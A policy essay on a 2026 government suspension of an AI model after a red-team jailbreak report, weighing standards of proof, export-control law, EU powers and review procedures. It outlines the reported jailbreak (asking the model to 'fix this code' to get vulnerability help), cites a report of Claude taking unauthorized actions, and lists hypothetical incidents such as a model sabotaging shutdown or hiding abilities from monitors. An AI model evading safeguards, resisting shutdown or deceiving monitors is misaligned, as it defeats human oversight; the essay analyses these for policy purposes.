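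Falling back to a weaker model probably deserved more attention in June. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all requests to find or repair flaws to Opus 4.8 for a few days, as it already did with blocked requests, while somebody tested Amazon's technique on harder code. The government feared that attackers would get Mythos-level help with those tasks, and the fallback would have removed any such help. If Mowshowitz is right that no classifier can separate such requests from ordinary programming, the fallback would have had to cover nearly all coding. Programmers would have suffered a serious loss, but everyone else could have kept using Fable.

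Restricting a model to verified users works only if the developer can verify them, which Anthropic couldn't do in June. OpenAI had more control over GPT-5.6, because it chose to start with partners that the US government had approved, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but objected to making it the norm. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and foreign partners. The restriction is also unfair to small organisations, which may need security help more than large ones but are less likely to be on a government's list.

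Withdrawal makes sense only if a fix is very unlikely. Officials rarely need to decide on withdrawal right away, because they can extend a suspension for as long as the evidence supports it.

CNAS also suggests measures that don't restrict the model. If a jailbreak enables many more people to carry out cyberattacks, the government can help secure the systems they are likely to attack. Securing systems takes longer than switching off a model, but it also protects against attacks that use downloadable models.

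### Suspending first and testing afterwards

One argument for a short suspension on weak evidence is that it is quick, easy to reverse and gives testers time. If a team can check a finding in three days, honest users lose three days of access, and nobody can exploit the flaw while the team works. The argument is strongest when a technique has just become public, no patch is ready and the possible harm is irreversible. Axios quotes a source familiar with the government's thinking who said that if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". If that is true, a voluntary pause of a few days might have prevented a suspension of nearly three weeks.

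But ongoing tests don't justify a suspension by themselves. The daily calculation is the same whether or not anyone is testing, so if p is too low to justify a suspension, it is too low on each of the three days.

A suspension also does some harm that doesn't depend on its length. Customers have to move their work to another model and, like rosiglitazone's patients, may not come back. Nolan reports that the order against Fable led politicians in France and Britain to warn against depending on technology that another country can switch off, and that a British MP said hospitals, companies and researchers there had been using the model. Those worries continued after Fable was restored. Suppose this one-off harm adds up to 20 units. With the earlier figures, a three-day suspension would be better than inaction only if p exceeded about 29%, more than twice the 12.5% threshold when only the daily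 harm is counted.

False alarms are another problem. If officials suspended every model for which p was just over 12.5%, about seven out of eight suspensions would prove unnecessary. Under the rule, this is acceptable because each real danger is so much worse than a false alarm, just as people accept unnecessary evacuations after bomb threats. But after several such suspensions, customers would stop relying on hosted models, developers would fight every order, and the next warning might get less attention even if it was right.

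A suspension can also draw attention to the flaw. Three days after the order, Moussouris published the core of Amazon's technique, which was to ask the model to "fix this code". Fable was offline, but anyone could try the same request on other models.

Transformer's article acknowledges that export controls can provide "friction and time", but says that friction isn't safety. Time is useful only if someone uses it to learn something. A suspension on weak evidence is therefore much easier to defend if the order specifies the test that would settle the matter and expires on a set date unless the test supports the finding.

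### Would the same standard halt all deployment?

Anthropic warned that recalls over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases. Testers can find a narrow jailbreak in any current model, so a rule that recalled models for having one would apply to all of them. Moussouris drew the same conclusion in a post on X, quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), saying that no new frontier models could be developed or released "if this is the administration's best take".

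The administration replied that its concern covered only models at or above the level of Mythos, which would have to go through the government first. This distinction is reasonable because, under the decision rule, a jailbreak of a more capable model has a larger H, so less certainty should be enough.

The distinction doesn't fully answer Anthropic, though, because the company was writing about new models from frontier developers, nearly all of which will soon pass the Mythos level. In June, Luta Security published Moussouris's prediction that many foreign and open-weight systems would match Fable and Mythos within months, and by September the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had partly borne it out. If the level stays fixed, a rule that a narrow jailbreak is enough for any model above it will soon cover every important release. If the level rises as attackers get better tools, the rule will keep applying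 to only a few models, but the models it exempts will be increasingly dangerous.

Events since June haven't really tested Anthropic's prediction. The government allowed Fable to return and GPT-5.6 to reach the public, although neither company claims that its model is free of narrow jailbreaks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or paused some training and releases over the summer, but that neither was stopping. This shows that developers can operate under quite demanding restrictions, but not that they could operate under a ban on narrow jailbreaks.

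Anthropic's later conduct weakens the broader argument that high standards for safeguards would make releases impossible. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company recently paused general releases because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The high standard delayed releases without ruling them out, although Anthropic set that standard itself and took nothing away from customers.

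Anthropic also doesn't object to recalls in principle. Two days before the shutdown, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted an essay in which Amodei wrote that the release of frontier models should be "blocked or reversed" if they don't meet high safety standards. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei's November essay suggests blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. This proposal resembles the administration's reply, but it depends on how good the safeguards are overall rather than whether somebody has got past them once.

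Anthropic's argument is therefore strong against any rule under which a narrow jailbreak alone is enough to force a model offline, even if the rule covers only very capable models. It doesn't work against a rule that also requires evidence that the jailbreak gives access to something dangerous, because most narrow jailbreaks wouldn't meet that requirement.

### If the bar is too low

By June 16, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter against the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised it and addressed it to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media counted at least 26 current and former heads of corporate security and 21 chief executives among the first 126 names.

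According to SC Media, the letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories said Amazon's technique only enabled code review, which they don't consider an offensive ability and which other American models and the Chinese Kimi model can also do. They also said that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones, and that the Chinese government probably has better models it hasn't disclosed. They argued that defenders therefore need good AI to find and repair flaws before their adversaries exploit them. They asked for rules based on scientific evidence and for restrictions no broader than public safety requires. Defense One (2026) adds that they called for transparent enforcement, with "appropriate time given to remediate".

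Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, said the letter's statements contradict each other. If Mythos-class models aren't uniquely good, defenders lose little by using something else, but if defenders badly need them, attackers probably want them too. Korman also noted that most defenders still couldn't use Mythos itself. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down offensive abilities that they had earlier described as a threat.

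The criticism is fair for the three weeks of the suspension, since defenders had barely started using Fable and its classifiers blocked a lot of security work anyway. The letter is more convincing about the aftermath. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". If developers expect punishment whenever a model helps someone find a flaw, they may remove that ability from all their models. Defenders would then lose it permanently, while attackers could keep using downloadable models that still had it. This loss would be much larger than the daily C of one suspension, and it would come more from the government's stated reasons for the order than from the order itself.

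A similar problem arose in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries on export controls, added restrictions on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the restrictions, says they threatened catastrophic delays for defenders before the group won exemptions for their work.

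A low standard of evidence would also let companies use red-team findings to harm their rivals. Every model has narrow jailbreaks, so a company with a capable red team could find one in a competitor's product and describe it in truthful but alarming terms. Amazon at least had a lot to lose from the suspension, as Anthropic's largest investor and cloud host, a double role that The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* calls uncomfortable. The next company to call the White House might have nothing to lose. Requiring a neutral team to show that the jailbreak gives access to something dangerous would remove most of this incentive, because a trivial finding would not easily pass that test, however alarmingly a rival described it.

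Developers that welcome outside testing expose themselves to more findings, so the companies that suffer most may not be the most careless. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* argues that the order slowed the most safety-focused laboratory relative to its competitors, though people can dispute that description of Anthropic. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government.

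Independent researchers may also become less open. Many use the models they test, or work with people who do, and want flaws fixed while the models stay available. If a report might lead to a shutdown, some will say nothing. The jailbreaker known as Pliny raised the problem of withheld findings in July 2026. Researchers also risk being drawn into a political fight. After Moussouris reviewed Amazon's report and criticised the order, Axios reported that the administration was calling her a "radical Democrat".

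Withheld findings leave no public record, so it is hard to know how many there are. If people who only want the flaw fixed stop reporting, a larger share of the remaining reports will come from people who want publicity or want to hurt a competitor. Officials would then have good reason to start with a lower p for each new finding, and might miss a serious one.

### If the bar is too high

Proof of harm usually comes after the harm, and Anthropic's proposed response to jailbreaks shows how waiting for it could go wrong. For the most severe class, the company promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity", and its example is a jailbreak that is actively causing devastation to power grids or banking systems. A government that waited for something similar before it acted would be responding to a disaster. Anthropic's scale also allows high ratings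 before an attack, so the example is probably just an extreme one.

Waiting allows harm even when nobody can see it. In the first example, with p at 30%, a suspension would prevent 12 units of expected harm a day and cause losses of 5 units a day. If officials spent 18 days gathering proof and did nothing else, they would allow 216 units of expected harm that a suspension would have prevented. A suspension of the same length would cause losses of 90 units.

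In *AISN #75*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, gives the best short argument against demanding too much proof in the Fable case. It argues that if people could easily get past Fable's safeguards, the model might pose the kind of foreseeable danger that would lead a government to intervene with any other technology. On this view, officials wouldn't have to wait for an attack, but they would need good evidence that the safeguards fail on the tasks that made the model too dangerous to release.

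How much proof to require also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A company can often restore its systems after a cyberattack, at great expense, and may learn from its logs how the attacker got in. A developer that learns of such an attack can still block the technique before many others use it. If a jailbreak helps someone make a contagious pathogen, the first successful use could be a disaster. Suspending a model at a 5% probability would be an overreaction to most hacking techniques, but waiting for 5% could be too slow for the pathogen jailbreak.

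## Who decides, and by what procedure

A standard of proof is useful only if somebody has the authority to apply it. In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had that authority, and he used an export law that requires no proof about jailbreaks. The European Commission gained a more suitable power seven weeks later. A bill in the US Congress would create another such power, but a red-team finding couldn't trigger it.

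| Power | What officials must find | Could a red-team finding be enough? | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | An unacceptable risk that certain countries' military intelligence will get the technology | Yes, if officials think it shows that risk | Mostly by negotiating |
| EU AI Act | That restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model is necessary and appropriate | It could start an evaluation | A hearing, then the EU courts |
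| US AI Kill Switch Act (still a bill) | That a serious incident has happened outside testing | No | A petition within 48 hours, or a federal appeals court |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | These laws contain no removal power | No | Not applicable |

### The export-control letter

Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking, and that the Commerce Department had used the method to block sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they didn't have to approve this letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, confirmed to Congress that no other agency had reviewed it, according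 to S&P Global.

The letter cited an "unacceptable risk" that the models would reach military-intelligence users. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* points out that the letter didn't mention cybersecurity or Amazon. Lutnick therefore didn't have to show that Amazon's jailbreak worked or that it gave attackers anything new.

It is doubtful whether the law allowed this. The main question in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology isn't the same as its release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export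 controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers, so access gradually transfers the technology. Anthropic itself has complained about such training. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The government could also reply, as Rozenshtein raises, that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it helps somebody build a controlled cyber tool. That fits the worry about jailbreaks much better, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not any particular kind of answer.

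The rule Lutnick cited also concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered every foreign national.

No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 to have the order canceled, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warns against assuming that the government would have lost, because courts defer heavily to it on national security. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic would win if a judge considered the merits, but that suing would mostly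 end its chance of a settlement.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which Rep. Sam Liccardo's office published. They asked for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision and the names of the organisations that prepared them. They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, have the same capability, and whether the department tested every model against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restriction, and who would decide.

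These are good questions for any suspension, and the members offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary. They asked for a reply by June 26, the day Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, he reported "significant progress" and said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios notes that he didn't explain what that meant. The public therefore never learned what technical result had justified the suspension or would have ended it.

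### The unpublished framework

Ten days before the order against Fable, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. The American Bazaar reports that the White House stressed this was not a licensing system. The director of the NSA decides which models the scheme covers, according to Fortune (2026).

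The White House finished the framework for these reviews in early August and decided not to publish it, although it is unclassified. The tests and the threshold for coverage are classified. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the White House doesn't share everything unclassified with the public. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. Various officials, rather than a single office, carry out the review. The reported details don't include what happens when someone jailbreaks a model already on sale.

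Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass them. That doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret, because officials can tell a developer how long it has to answer a finding, and who will hear its objections, without revealing any test questions.

The scheme is also not fully voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the order's pathway.

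### The AI Kill Switch Act

Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the four members who wrote to Lutnick, argues in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) that the government had to improvise with a trade law because it had no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model, in proportion to the danger.

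The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It behaved in a way its developer or operator didn't intend, and killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

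The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. A tester could show that a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, and the Secretary still couldn't use this power until something happened outside the test. Lieu's article describes a power over models that pose a catastrophic risk, which is considerably broader than the bill's wording. The exclusion protects developers from a shutdown over a harmless demonstration and makes them less afraid of outside testers, but it sets the bar too high for severe jailbreaks.

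The bill also might not cover new models. It applies to a developer only if the technology earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means one particular model, Fable would have been exempt three days after its launch. The Secretary could change the definition by rule.

The appeal procedure is better. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The Secretary would have five days to answer the request for reconsideration, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and Congress would receive a report on the reasons for it. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends.

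### The European Union

Articles 90 to 93 of the EU's AI Act set out a sequence of powers over general-purpose models. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the facts and the reasons. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, and the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the API or to the source code.

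After that, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2, 2026. That month, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story reposted by Lieu's office, reported that the EU could now inspect models, restrict their access to its market and fine their developers.

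The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal and recall are much harsher, but the clause on them has no such condition, so only the general requirement that the measure be necessary and appropriate applies. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a milder measure.

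The developer gets more protection than Anthropic had in June. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, though it can act sooner in an emergency. If a tester had sent the panel Amazon's report, the model could have been evaluated on harder code before any decision. But the Commission can remove a model only from the EU market, so attackers elsewhere could keep using it.

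### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none gives officials the power to take a model offline. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls all three transparency legislation. They require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and states can fine those that don't comply. A red-team finding could still matter in California, where a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer claimed that nobody could jailbreak its model for help with a biological weapon, and a red team did so, the developer might face a fine.

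### How software security records a disagreement

None of these powers comes with a public record of what the tester found and what the developer disputes. Software security has had one for years through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives publicly known flaws an ID number and a short description. Many vendors assign the numbers for their own products, but a researcher who disagrees with a vendor's decision can appeal to an organisation higher up in the programme.

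If the parties disagree about whether something is a security flaw, the programme can keep the record and mark it "disputed", usually with a note explaining the objection. It can also reject a record that turns out to be wrong, but its number remains, so people can see that somebody made the claim and that it was rejected.

A case from 2023 shows both the value and the weakness of this system. Somebody obtained a CVE number for an old bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and the US government's vulnerability database scored it 9.8 out of 10. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, objected that the bug only made the program wait for the wrong length of time before retrying. The CVE programme declined to reject the record but marked it as disputed, and the database later cut the score to 3.3. Anyone who looks up the number now sees the objection, but before the database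 cut the score, security scanners could have flagged the bug to companies as critical.

In June, a similar record for Fable could have shown, without including the prompts, that Amazon had reported a bypass, that Anthropic accepted the result but denied that it added any dangerous ability, and that no neutral team had tested it on harder code. Officials would still have to decide whether to act on a finding marked as disputed, but marking it would prevent the developer from suppressing the finding and the tester's first description from becoming the accepted one.

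### CNAS's procedure

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. Its steps, applied to Amazon's finding, would go roughly like this:

1. **Intake.** The agencies receive the report itself. In June, senior officials heard about it from chief executives on the phone.
2. **Reproduction.** Their testers repeat the attack and try variants, which would have been the more informative part in June.
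3. **Testing across models.** They try the same technique on other companies' models, which would have checked Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 and others could do as much.
4. **Severity rating.** They rate the jailbreak on CNAS's four axes.
5. **Matched response.** The government chooses a response in proportion to the rating, from a patch to cutting off public access.

The agencies would also share what they learned across the government and meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

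The main strength of this procedure is that the tests come before the response. CNAS accepts that the process would only give the government a reliable account of the threat, not make the decision for it. But the procedure has no deadlines, no guidance on what to do while the tests are running, and no right for the developer to reply or appeal. A government could follow all five steps and still surprise the developer with an order at the end.

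### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's proposal is stronger on legal authority but vaguer about individual reports. On the night of the shutdown, the company called for the power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under a fuller version that Amodei had published two days earlier, a qualified third party would test each powerful model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model if it found the risks unacceptable in light of that assessment, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

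Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals that shares its title with Amodei's essay, proposes rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The rules would apply only to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and penalties would rise with repeated violations.

Amodei would let the government block or reverse a release. But an assessment before release can't cover a jailbreak that somebody finds afterwards, as happened with Fable. CNAS's process could supply the missing tests, and a statute like the one Anthropic wants could set the limits that CNAS leaves out.

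### A fair procedure

The developer should get the evidence in writing at the start. Anthropic had to guess which report led to the order. Governments sometimes need to protect a source, but there is little point in hiding a jailbreak from the company that has to fix it. If part of the evidence is classified, officials can show it to employees with security clearance.

How long the developer gets to reply should depend on the danger. For a narrow jailbreak that only the tester and the government know about, two or three days seems reasonable, since that is enough time to rerun the prompts and test other models. If a jailbreak for biological weapons is spreading online, officials may have to suspend the model within hours and hear the reply afterwards. A developer that has had the report for a week without answering has a weaker claim to more time.

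A team with no stake in the result should reproduce the finding. AISI was an obvious candidate in June, because it had already tested Fable and doesn't sell models. But Lutnick's order covered all foreign nationals, so it could have shut out AISI's British testers. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, whom the company might have needed to fix the problem, as Rozenshtein observes. An emergency order should always exempt the people who are testing or repairing the model.

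Emergency orders also need an end date. The restriction on Fable applied "until further notice", and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't set a time limit either. US drug law is better, because a company that has to stop distributing an opioid can have a hearing within ten days. An AI order could expire after a week unless the neutral team's results support it. Only the developer has a reason to hurry under an open-ended order, and a deadline would give the government a reason to start testing immediately.

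Officials should publish their reasons, even if they leave out the technique. A useful notice would state the kind of harm, what the tests found, which other models the testers tried, and what the developer must do to get the model back online. Other developers could then check their own models for the same fault. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* similarly urged the Commerce Department in June to explain the threat and the steps that would end it.

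An appeal against a shutdown order should go to someone who didn't make the original decision. A judge only has to decide whether officials had real evidence and considered milder responses, not whether the jailbreak is dangerous. The order can stay in force during the appeal, but a ruling two months later does little for a company that has already lost its customers.

The full procedure takes staff and time, and a government that handles hundreds of reports can't hold a hearing for each one. Most findings end with the developer willingly patching the model, and the government needs the full procedure only to issue an order against the developer's wishes.

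### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to call Amazon's finding trivial. It also ran the comparison with other models and chose the outside expert who reviewed the report. Axios predicted that Anthropic's wider proposals would draw accusations that it wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The rules would apply only to very large developers, so small competitors would be exempt, but a company just above the threshold might find them harder to afford than Anthropic would.

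Amazon had conflicting interests. It invests in Anthropic and is its cloud host, so it could lose money from the suspension. But it also develops its own models, and every large company has reasons to please the White House. It is still unclear whether the White House asked for the tests. One press account that Mowshowitz cites describes them as routine, because Fable runs on Amazon's systems. Testers should have to disclose who asked for the work and what they stand to gain or lose from the result. Such interests are a good reason not to act on the tester's description alone, though they don't justify ignoring the finding.

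The government had the most power and possibly the most serious conflict of interest. It was already fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain blacklist that followed their dispute about military uses of AI. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. David Sacks denied that the disputes were connected. Fable's quick return is some evidence against a plan to destroy the company, but it doesn't show that officials would have treated a friendlier developer the same way.

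Officials can also be biased towards leniency. The administration wants American AI companies to succeed, and a long suspension could have damaged confidence in the whole industry. A developer on good terms with the White House might therefore keep a dangerous model online. Neil Chilson, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls approval without standards a "beauty contest" in which companies compete to please the regulator. The problem is worse because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the secret framework for assessing their own models, as The Next Web reports, while companies that weren't invited don't know what is in it.

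CNAS's two agencies aren't entirely neutral either. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order. The NSA reportedly wanted export controls before Fable came out, and it gathers intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws, so it may not want everyone to have a tool that finds and fixes them. Both have expertise that would be hard to replace. They could still run the tests if a team outside the government repeated the important ones and published the totals, and if neither agency made the final decision.

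The EU's arrangement is somewhat better, because the law requires the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of AI developers. But the Commission makes the decision, and it also wants to build up Europe's AI industry. An American company ordered off the European market would point that out, and the best answer would be a test result that the company's own engineers could reproduce.
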